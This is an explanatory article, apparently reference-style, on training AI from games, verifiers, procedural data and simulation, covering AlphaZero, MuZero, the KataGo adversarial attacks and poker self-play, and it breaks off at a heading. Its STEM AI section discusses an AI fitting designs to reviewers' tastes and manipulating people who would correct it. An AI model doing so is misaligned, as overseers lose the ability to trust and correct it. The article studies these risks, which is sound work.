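# Training AI on games, formal mathematics, synthetic data and simulation instead of human-written data

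## What it means to train without human-written data

In training without human-written data, a computer program supplies the experience that an AI system learns from. The program may contain the rules of chess, generate arithmetic problems, check mathematical proofs or simulate a robot's body. Most AI systems in wide use today learn mainly from text, images and recordings that people made. The best-known exception is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

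In data-free training, no human-written examples or demonstrations change the system's internal numbers, though people may still write the rules, the rewards and the code. Tabula rasa training also requires the system to start from random numbers, with no earlier training. A phase of training can easily be data-free without being tabula rasa. For example, developers often have a model practise on machine-made problems after it has already learned from much of the internet.

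The idea has recently attracted a lot of money. David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, considers language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. His startup, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence using the methods of DeepMind's game-playing systems. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, gave its valuation as $5 billion.

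### Learning from human text

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers might learn to combine edges into faces. Training produces the edge detectors by adjusting the weights, without anyone programming them.

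A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the words "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one the human author wrote. Training on billions or trillions of such examples produces what developers call a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained further for particular uses.

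The amounts of human writing used in training are very large. Dolma, a public collection of training text, holds three trillion tokens, and 85.3% of it comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every stage of making a more recent open model. They trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly crawled web text and academic PDFs. The larger version took roughly 56 days, with about 47 spent on the base model and about nine on everything afterwards.

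A network that predicts human-written text well has to learn whatever helps the prediction, including grammar, facts, what authors tend to believe and want, and how they persuade each other. Much of the safety interest in training without human-written data comes from this.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A program learning noughts and crosses might start with random moves and gradually favour the moves that came before wins. The score is called the reward, such as +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, usually a probability for each possible action in each situation. On an empty board, a policy might take the centre square 80% of the time.

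*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formal goal, which is to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The goal includes later rewards because good play often means accepting no reward now in order to win twenty moves later.

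In reinforcement learning from human judgement, developers commonly ask raters which of two answers they prefer and train the model towards the preferred kind. The data-free version replaces the raters with a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether an answer is right. For example, a few lines of code can confirm that every row, column and box of a completed Sudoku contains each digit once. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the procedure for language models. For each question, the model generates several candidate answers, a₁ to a_G, and the verifier V assigns each a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with another question.

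Nobody shows the model a worked solution during this cycle. It has to find a right answer itself, so it can in principle arrive at methods that no person has written down. But a model that never finds a right answer gets no reward to learn from.

This method is powerful because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of integration. A generator creates a function f and differentiates it, which is routine. The model must then recover f from the derivative, which can be hard, but the verifier only has to compare the answer with the original f. Similarly, a program can quickly check whether a proposed route through a network visits every point exactly once, even when finding such a route would take impractically long. Zeng and colleagues therefore see a long-term prospect of training models on problems that humans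 cannot easily solve. But this works only for problems whose answers a program can verify. A program can check a Sudoku or run a piece of code, but no comparable program can check whether an essay is wise, so the strongest examples of data-free training come from games, mathematics and programming.

### Four sources of data

The oldest source is self-play, in which a system generates its own experience by playing against, or working with, copies or past versions of itself. In chess, for example, one network might choose the moves for both White and Black and learn from the result. The opponent improves whenever the learner does, so the two stay roughly matched in strength. Zhang and colleagues list convergence to inferior strategies and heavy computation among the limitations of self-play. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree-search methods outside game-playing, found that the term is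 also used loosely, with many papers on single-player problems claiming self-play although they never train a policy against another version of itself.

A second source is a program that generates problems with checkable answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such generators, each with its own verifier, in subjects including algebra, logic, graph theory and common games. The programs create problems on demand, so the supply is practically unlimited, and users can set the difficulty.

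Other programs generate sequences from which a network learns by next-token prediction, as it would from web text, without needing a reward. One widely used type consists of brackets that must close in the right order, so that after "( [" the square bracket has to close before the round one. Data generated by a formal grammar or another simple program is called procedural data. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes training on compact procedural examples before broader language training as an established approach. The sequences have no meaning, but researchers hope that learning to keep track of their structure prepares a network for meaningful text.

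The remaining source is simulation of physical systems. A simulator is a program that computes how such a system changes over time. Given the force at each joint of a robot's leg, for example, it might compute where the leg will be a hundredth of a second later. A robot's control policy can learn inside the simulator by reinforcement learning, or a second network can learn to reproduce the output of a slow scientific simulation faster. The important difference from games is that a simulator only approximates the real system. A program that wins under the rules of chess wins at real chess, but a policy trained on a simulated leg can come to depend on the simulation's errors.

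All four are distinct from synthetic data in the broad sense, which is any artificially generated information that imitates real data. Much of it is text that one language model generated to train another. In distillation, for instance, a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. No person wrote those outputs, but if the teacher learned from human text, the student still learns from human writing indirectly.

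### Why the difficulty of tasks matters

Self-play adjusts its own difficulty, but a problem generator does not, and a badly chosen setting can stop learning altogether. The common training algorithms for language models take several attempts at the same problem and shift the model towards the attempts that scored better than the rest. If three of eight attempts succeed, the algorithm can shift the model towards those three. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt has the same score and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

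Zeng and colleagues designed 400 environments by hand, each with a generator that produces problems and a verifier that checks answers, and made the problems harder as the model improved. In the sorting environment, training begins with very short lists. Once the model correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at the hardest current level, the program adds a level with longer lists, and it drops the easiest levels as the range moves up. The researchers tested this on a small model that was no longer improving much from its earlier reinforcement learning. Training across all 400 environments raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing the earlier training raised it by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing. The two methods differed both in their problems and in how they chose the difficulty. In a separate experiment that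 held the environment constant, adaptive difficulty also did better than fixed difficulty ranges, including on 50 kinds of problem that were absent from training.

Another option is to hand the choice of tasks to a model. Training then has two roles, a proposer that invents tasks and a solver that attempts them, and one model may play both. In the system that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe, a language model might write a short Python program together with an input. The computer runs the program to obtain the true output, and the same model, now as solver, has to predict that output without running anything. The proposer needs a reward of its own, or it could fill the training with trivial tasks. Zhao and colleagues have the solver make n attempts and call its success rate s. The proposer's reward is

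- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1,
- 1 − s otherwise.

A task that the solver always or never gets right thus earns the proposer nothing. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right six times earns 0.25, and one that it gets right once earns 0.875. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a preference for moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost always fails, while a slightly harder task earns nothing.

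They also present the scheme as the last step in a progression. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations requires questions, worked reasoning and answers. Reinforcement learning with a verifier usually requires only questions and answers, and a self-proposing model requires neither. The word "zero" in their title applies only to this phase, because they started from base models already pretrained on human text.

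### The STEM AI proposal

Such methods also interest safety researchers. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, examined a plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then inspect what happens inside the network, using methods known as transparency tools, to make sure that it considers nothing beyond those problems. The plan tries to avoid a system that models people, because one with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be far less able to deceive anyone.

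Hubinger relies here on an argument from Kumar and Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to human reviewers probably is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, it may have fitted the design to their preferences, which makes their approval less useful as an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They also worry about ordinary programming errors, because a faulty system that understands human psychology is better able to manipulate the people who would correct it. They think the risk depends on the source of the training data, since an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment seems significantly less likely to develop models of humans than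 one trained on human text and video.

Hubinger assessed every proposal on four criteria, and STEM AI's results were mixed. Outer alignment is whether people would like a system that pursued its training objective perfectly. He thinks they probably wouldn't like this one, because the best possible problem-solver would tend to acquire subsidiary goals that put it in conflict with humans. Inner alignment is whether training produces a system that pursues the intended objective. Hubinger finds this unclear, and notes that a model confined to its own problems could still build other models that are not. He thinks training competitiveness, which is whether a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead, depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language. Later developments have not settled this in STEM AI's favour. The reasoning systems that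 reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, including a version of Google's Gemini, grew out of work on language models.

The last criterion, performance competitiveness, is whether the finished system could do the work that people want from advanced AI. Hubinger calls this one of the biggest obstacles for STEM AI. A system that knows only science could not fill most jobs, though he says advances in areas such as protein folding might be worth more than everything it could not do. Another objection is that STEM AI, unlike the other ten proposals, cannot help with alignment research, because that work requires thinking about humans. It might therefore speed up the technology for building dangerous AI without making such AI any safer.

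Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system is hard to use well if it has no idea what people want. They also acknowledge that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, so the absence of human models is a matter of degree.

STEM AI therefore depends on how capable a system can become when a program supplies its tasks and checks its answers. It also depends on how free of human input such a system is, given that people choose the problems and write the rules and rewards. Every method of data-free training bears on these two factual questions.

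## Self-play with search in chess and Go

Chess and Go show most clearly how strong a system can become when a program supplies all its experience. DeepMind's first successful Go program, AlphaGo, still learned partly from people. One of its networks first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through self-play. In March 2016, a version of AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

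Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games. It started from random weights and was given only the rules (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

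### The training loop

Both programs use a single neural network f with weights θ. It takes a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s). The first, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, v, estimates the final result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Both outputs are close to meaningless at the start of training.

Training repeats four steps:

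1. In each position, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero explores 800 of them per move during training. The search produces a second list of move probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does.
2. The program picks a move at random according to π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
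3. The program stores each position together with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, and the next games use the new weights.

The fourth step minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. For example, if the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when p equals π. The last term is a small constant c times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages extreme weights that fit the stored games too closely.

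### How the search selects a move

The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. One simulation walks down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates this position once, and the program updates the statistics of every move along the path. For each move a in position s, the tree stores

- N(s,a), the number of simulations that have passed through the move,
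- Q(s,a), the average evaluation of the positions they reached, and
- P(s,a), the probability that the network gave the move at first sight.

At every step of the walk, the program chooses the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)) · [c₁ + log((Σ_b N(s,b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)].

Here Σ_b N(s,b) is the number of simulations so far through all the moves b in the position, and Q runs from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. This version of the formula comes from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which sets c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652 and keeps AlphaZero's constants for board games.

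If 100 simulations have passed through a position with three legal moves, the square root is 10 and the term in square brackets is about 1.255.

| Move | N | Q | P | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.103 | 0.703 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.121 | 0.621 |
| C | 10 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.228 | 0.708 |

The next simulation tries move C, although C has the lowest average, because the program has examined it so little. If the new position gets a poor evaluation of 0.26, C's average falls to 0.46 and its total to about 0.67. The simulation after that tries A. The search thus uses most of its simulations on moves that look good while still checking moves it has rarely tried.

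When the search ends, the program sets each π_a in proportion to N(s,a)^(1/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the program prefers the most visited move. With τ = 1, the visits in the table give search probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the network had given these moves 50%, 30% and 20%. Training therefore raises the network's probability for A and lowers it for C in similar positions. If the network matched the search exactly, the second term of the loss would fall from about 0.94 to 0.90.

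### Why the search improves the network

A network evaluates a position in one pass. The search examines the moves that could follow, so it can find that an attractive move loses to a reply three moves later. It also applies the rules of the game, so when a simulation reaches the end, the actual result replaces the network's estimate. Silver and colleagues add that averaging over many positions partly cancels out the network's errors.

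AlphaGo Zero plays far better with search than without it. Silver and colleagues rated the final version at 5,185 Elo with search, and at 3,055 when the network played its most probable move without searching. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Each round of training moves some of the benefit of search into the network, and the better network makes the next search stronger.

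Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the value of search during training more directly, on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced the search-based targets with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience without looking ahead. The network learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. In another test, networks trained with more simulations per move improved faster. Even six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough for effective learning.

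### Results against other programs

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the AlphaGo version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, and its opponent used 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the strongest human professionals 60–0 online.

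AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so its 100–0 win can't be credited entirely to dropping human games. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes were each worth about 600 Elo points. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Master used the same algorithm and design as AlphaGo Zero, but with human data and handcrafted features added. It was rated 4,858, about 330 points below AlphaGo Zero. Human games therefore seem to have been unnecessary in Go, and perhaps a slight handicap.

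AlphaZero made the method less specific to Go. It allows for draws and no longer exploits the symmetry of the Go board. It also generates every game with the latest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only after it had beaten the previous best by a margin of 55%. The chess run took nine hours and 44 million games, and the shogi run 12 hours and 24 million games. These times are short because 5,000 TPUs generated the games in parallel; a single TPU would have needed about five years for the chess games.

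In the first matches, of 100 games each, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

The chess result caused an argument. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the scores not particularly meaningful in a statement to Chess.com, which the forum user Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, but the match gave both programs exactly one minute for every move, which made that work useless. Romstad also objected that the Stockfish version was a year old and ran with far more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested. The Register's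 *Checkmate* (2017) reported a similar complaint about the time limit. Other critics, according to chess24's summary of the dispute, thought DeepMind had given Stockfish too little memory, one gigabyte, for storing positions it had already analysed.

DeepMind then ran a more careful match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess world championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, both by large margins, and it beat Stockfish even when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo.

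These matches resolved the main objections. The hardware comparison remains inexact because Stockfish could not use TPUs, and ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* listed AlphaZero's four TPUs among the original complaints. But AlphaZero did not win by searching more positions, since it examined only about 60,000 per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

Game-specific programs already played chess and shogi well before AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. AlphaZero's method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network cannot play Go.

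### MuZero and learned models

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. This seriously limits its use outside board games, because exact rules are often unavailable there. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a substitute for the rules.

MuZero's model has three connected functions. The representation function h turns recent observations, such as images of the board or screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted immediate reward. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, the same outputs as AlphaZero's network. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once to the real position, then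 g three times.

During training, MuZero runs its model forward through five consecutive actions from a real game. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the later result, and the predicted move probabilities with those from the search. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of these three quantities, so it doesn't need to look like a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one.

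MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network per evaluation. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best method in 42 of them. The learned model was more dependable in Go than in Atari. In Go, performance kept improving as search time increased to ten seconds per move, although MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to errors in the model.

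"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" describes MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules, but this is true only of the moves it imagines. A program with the real rules still runs every game, supplies the legal moves in the current position and determines who won.

### The attacks on KataGo

The match scores measure how well these programs play against opponents who are trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for opponents specialized in beating one program, KataGo. KataGo learns through AlphaZero-style self-play and is the strongest publicly available Go program, far stronger than any human.

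Their adversary started from random weights and trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could query that network but not see its weights. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game, training began against an early, weak version of KataGo and gradually moved to stronger ones.

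The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game finishes when both players pass, and the adversary led KataGo to pass while KataGo was still behind under the computer scoring rules. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

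Researchers repeated the attack on the protected version of KataGo and found a more serious exploit. In Go, a connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

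This cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unprotected KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often with more search, but even with ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, so, as in rock-paper-scissors, no single ranking can describe who beats whom.

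People can also use the strategy themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since reproduced the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Pelrine did not need access to the network to exploit the vulnerability, which suggests that it is more than an accident of one network's weights.

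### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 test games against a version playing with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

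Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which they trained through its own self-play until it reached professional level. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

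New attacks succeeded against every defence:

| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger cycle | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Final adversary of the race | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained cyclic adversary | 81% | 512 |
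| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The other attacks are all variations on the ring. The defences increased the computation needed for attacks, and some attacks worked only against limited search. The separately trained adversary in the table, for example, won just 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 simulations, although training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

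### Positions that self-play does not reach

In self-play, both sides use the same network and so make the same mistakes. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring-shaped group as safe, neither side is likely to attack it, and the games rarely contain the capture that would correct the error. AlphaZero-style programs add random noise to the move probabilities at the root of the search so that games vary, but a cyclic attack needs a long series of moves that look bad until the last few. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, so the ones that remain are those a copy of the same player is unlikely to exploit.

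Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the vulnerability, since changing the network did not remove it. They suggest that playing an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning, and their results give some reason to suspect one. During the arms race, KataGo played many games against cyclic attacks and learned to beat each adversary it had met, but it still lost to slightly different rings. Humans would find these differences subtle and barely relevant to the defence. Missing positions therefore explain only part of the failure, because the network also generalised poorly from the positions it did see.

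In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent could exploit, but the KataGo results show that self-play in practice can remain far from one. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, because the attacking side of their arms race used 18 times as much as the defending side. They also recommend trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents or aim directly at an equilibrium, as DeepMind's DeepNash does in the board game Stratego.

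## Self-play when information is hidden: poker and Stratego

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players hold private cards. This makes AlphaZero's method fail, because the best play is often random and the value of a move depends on how often the player makes it.

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every move earns zero on average. Rock, for example, loses one point to paper 40% of the time and wins two points from scissors 20% of the time. A program that looks one move ahead, as a chess program does, will therefore give all three moves the same value.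 Nothing in the search favours the 40-40-20 mixture over always playing rock, although an opponent could easily beat that by always playing paper.

Poker also involves beliefs about the hidden cards. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that a player who bets only with the best possible hand wins very little with it, because opponents learn to fold. A good player has to plan for every hand they might hold, including the weak ones they will bluff with. The same cards and bets can be worth more or less depending on what each side believes about the other, so a network given only the cards and bets can't assign the position a single correct value.

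### The minimax guarantee

Two-player zero-sum games have a property that makes them unusually suitable for self-play. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y, where either strategy may be random. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value v such that

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v.

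The first player therefore has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second has one that concedes at most v on average. Together these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If the rules favour neither side, or the players alternate seats, v averages to zero. An equilibrium player then cannot lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the strategy.

A program can learn to beat people without studying them because the equilibrium depends only on the rules, and the guarantee covers every opponent. But an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit mistakes. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. In poker, an equilibrium strategy usually makes a profit anyway, because human players make errors that lose money against it.

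### Regret matching

Regret matching is a simple way to find an equilibrium through repeated play. After each round, a player works out what each action would have earned against the opponent's move and subtracts what the player did earn. The difference is the regret for that action, and the player keeps a running total for each one. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

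Suppose A and B play ordinary rock-paper-scissors for one point. Both choose their first move at random, and A's rock loses to B's paper. Paper would have earned A 0 instead of −1, and scissors would have earned +1, so A's regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. B won and has no positive regrets, so B continues to play at random. In the second round, A's scissors lose to B's rock.

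| Player A | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A's favourite move has changed from scissors to paper, and it may keep changing for a long time. But if both players use the rule, each player's average strategy over all the rounds approaches a one-third chance of each move.

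A player's total regret R_T after T rounds is the gap between what the best single action would have earned and what the player's strategies earned. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual bound, R_T ≤ k√T for some constant k, so regret per round falls towards zero.

Low regret leads to an equilibrium because it limits how much either player could gain by changing strategy. Suppose each player's regret per round has fallen to ε, and A has averaged w points per round. No single action would have earned A more than w + ε against B's average strategy. B has averaged −w, so no single action by B would have held A's average strategy below w − ε. Either player could therefore gain at most 2ε by switching away from their average strategy. This argument requires B's gain to equal A's loss, so it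 does not carry over to games in general.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

A poker hand involves a series of decisions, so there are far too many complete strategies to keep a regret total for each. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead runs regret matching separately at every information set, which is everything a player can see when making a decision. In poker, this is the player's own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far.

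The version of CFR behind the poker program Pluribus repeats four steps:

1. The program simulates a hand using the current strategies of all the players, which are random at first.
2. It selects one player and works out what each alternative action would have earned at each of that player's decisions. It also follows the later decisions that those alternatives would have led to.
3. It adds the differences to the regret totals at each information set.
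4. It updates the player's strategy by regret matching and starts again with another hand.

For example, suppose a player folds, calls and raises with equal probability, and these actions would earn −$100, $50 and $200. The strategy earns $50 on average, so the regrets are −150, 0 and 150. If this is the first visit to the information set, the player will raise every time on the second. The values are counterfactual because they assume the player reached this decision, whether or not the current strategy would lead there. The program can calculate them because it controls every player.

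Low regret at every information set implies low regret for the whole game. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy therefore converges to a Nash equilibrium. The main practical difficulty is memory, because the basic method stores numbers for every information set. According to Perolat and colleagues, the largest games that researchers have handled this way have about 10¹⁴ information sets.

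### DeepStack and Libratus

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker in which players may bet any amount they have, contains more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Early programs reduced it to about 10¹⁴ by treating similar hands and bets as identical, then solved the smaller game. This simplification weakened their play. In 2015, a program called Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 0.091 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that four other programs of this type could lose more than 3 big blinds per hand to an opponent who targeted their weaknesses, four times what they would lose by folding every hand.

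Their own program, DeepStack, never stores a complete strategy. It tracks the probability that it would have reached the current situation with each possible hand, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand. Before each action, it uses CFR to solve a small part of the game starting from these numbers. It looks only a few actions ahead, and a neural network estimates the value of every possible hand beyond that point. DeepStack then plays its move, discards the strategy and computes a new one at its next decision.

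The researchers trained DeepStack's main network on ten million randomly generated poker situations that they had solved by computer. If the network's error is below ε and the program runs T rounds of CFR, a perfect opponent would win less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ are constants. In actual play, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, which lets it decide in under five seconds on one consumer graphics card but removes this guarantee. It beat professional players over 44,000 hands by a statistically significant margin.

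Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017, according to Fortune (2019). It used 100 processors during the match. Libratus avoided having to value unfinished hands by searching only when it could calculate to the end of the hand.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm then built Pluribus for six players, where the minimax guarantee no longer applies. They explain one reason with a game in which several lemonade sellers choose places on a ring, each wanting to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller chooses a place from a different equilibrium, the sellers will probably not be evenly spaced. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because strategies from different equilibria still form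 an equilibrium together. With more players, there is also no known efficient way to find an equilibrium, and CFR is not guaranteed to converge to one.

Brown and Sandholm therefore stopped aiming for equilibrium and tried instead to beat strong humans. Their program, Pluribus, used CFR to compute a rough strategy for the whole game through self-play, without data from hands played by humans. This took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

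During play, Pluribus used only two processors to search for a better strategy in the current situation. At the end of its lookahead, it let each player choose among four strategies for continuing: the original strategy and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. A one-sided plan, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, scores poorly in this search because an opponent can switch to the reply that beats it.

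In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Facebook AI estimates that this would be about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results were statistically significant, though Ferguson's individual loss was not.

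Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus had a lower win rate than Libratus and DeepStack. Pluribus still showed that self-play can produce a superhuman strategy without the guarantee. That result may depend on the game. Poker offers few legitimate opportunities to cooperate, and Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that common self-play methods fail in some simple games with more than two players.

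### ReBeL and public beliefs

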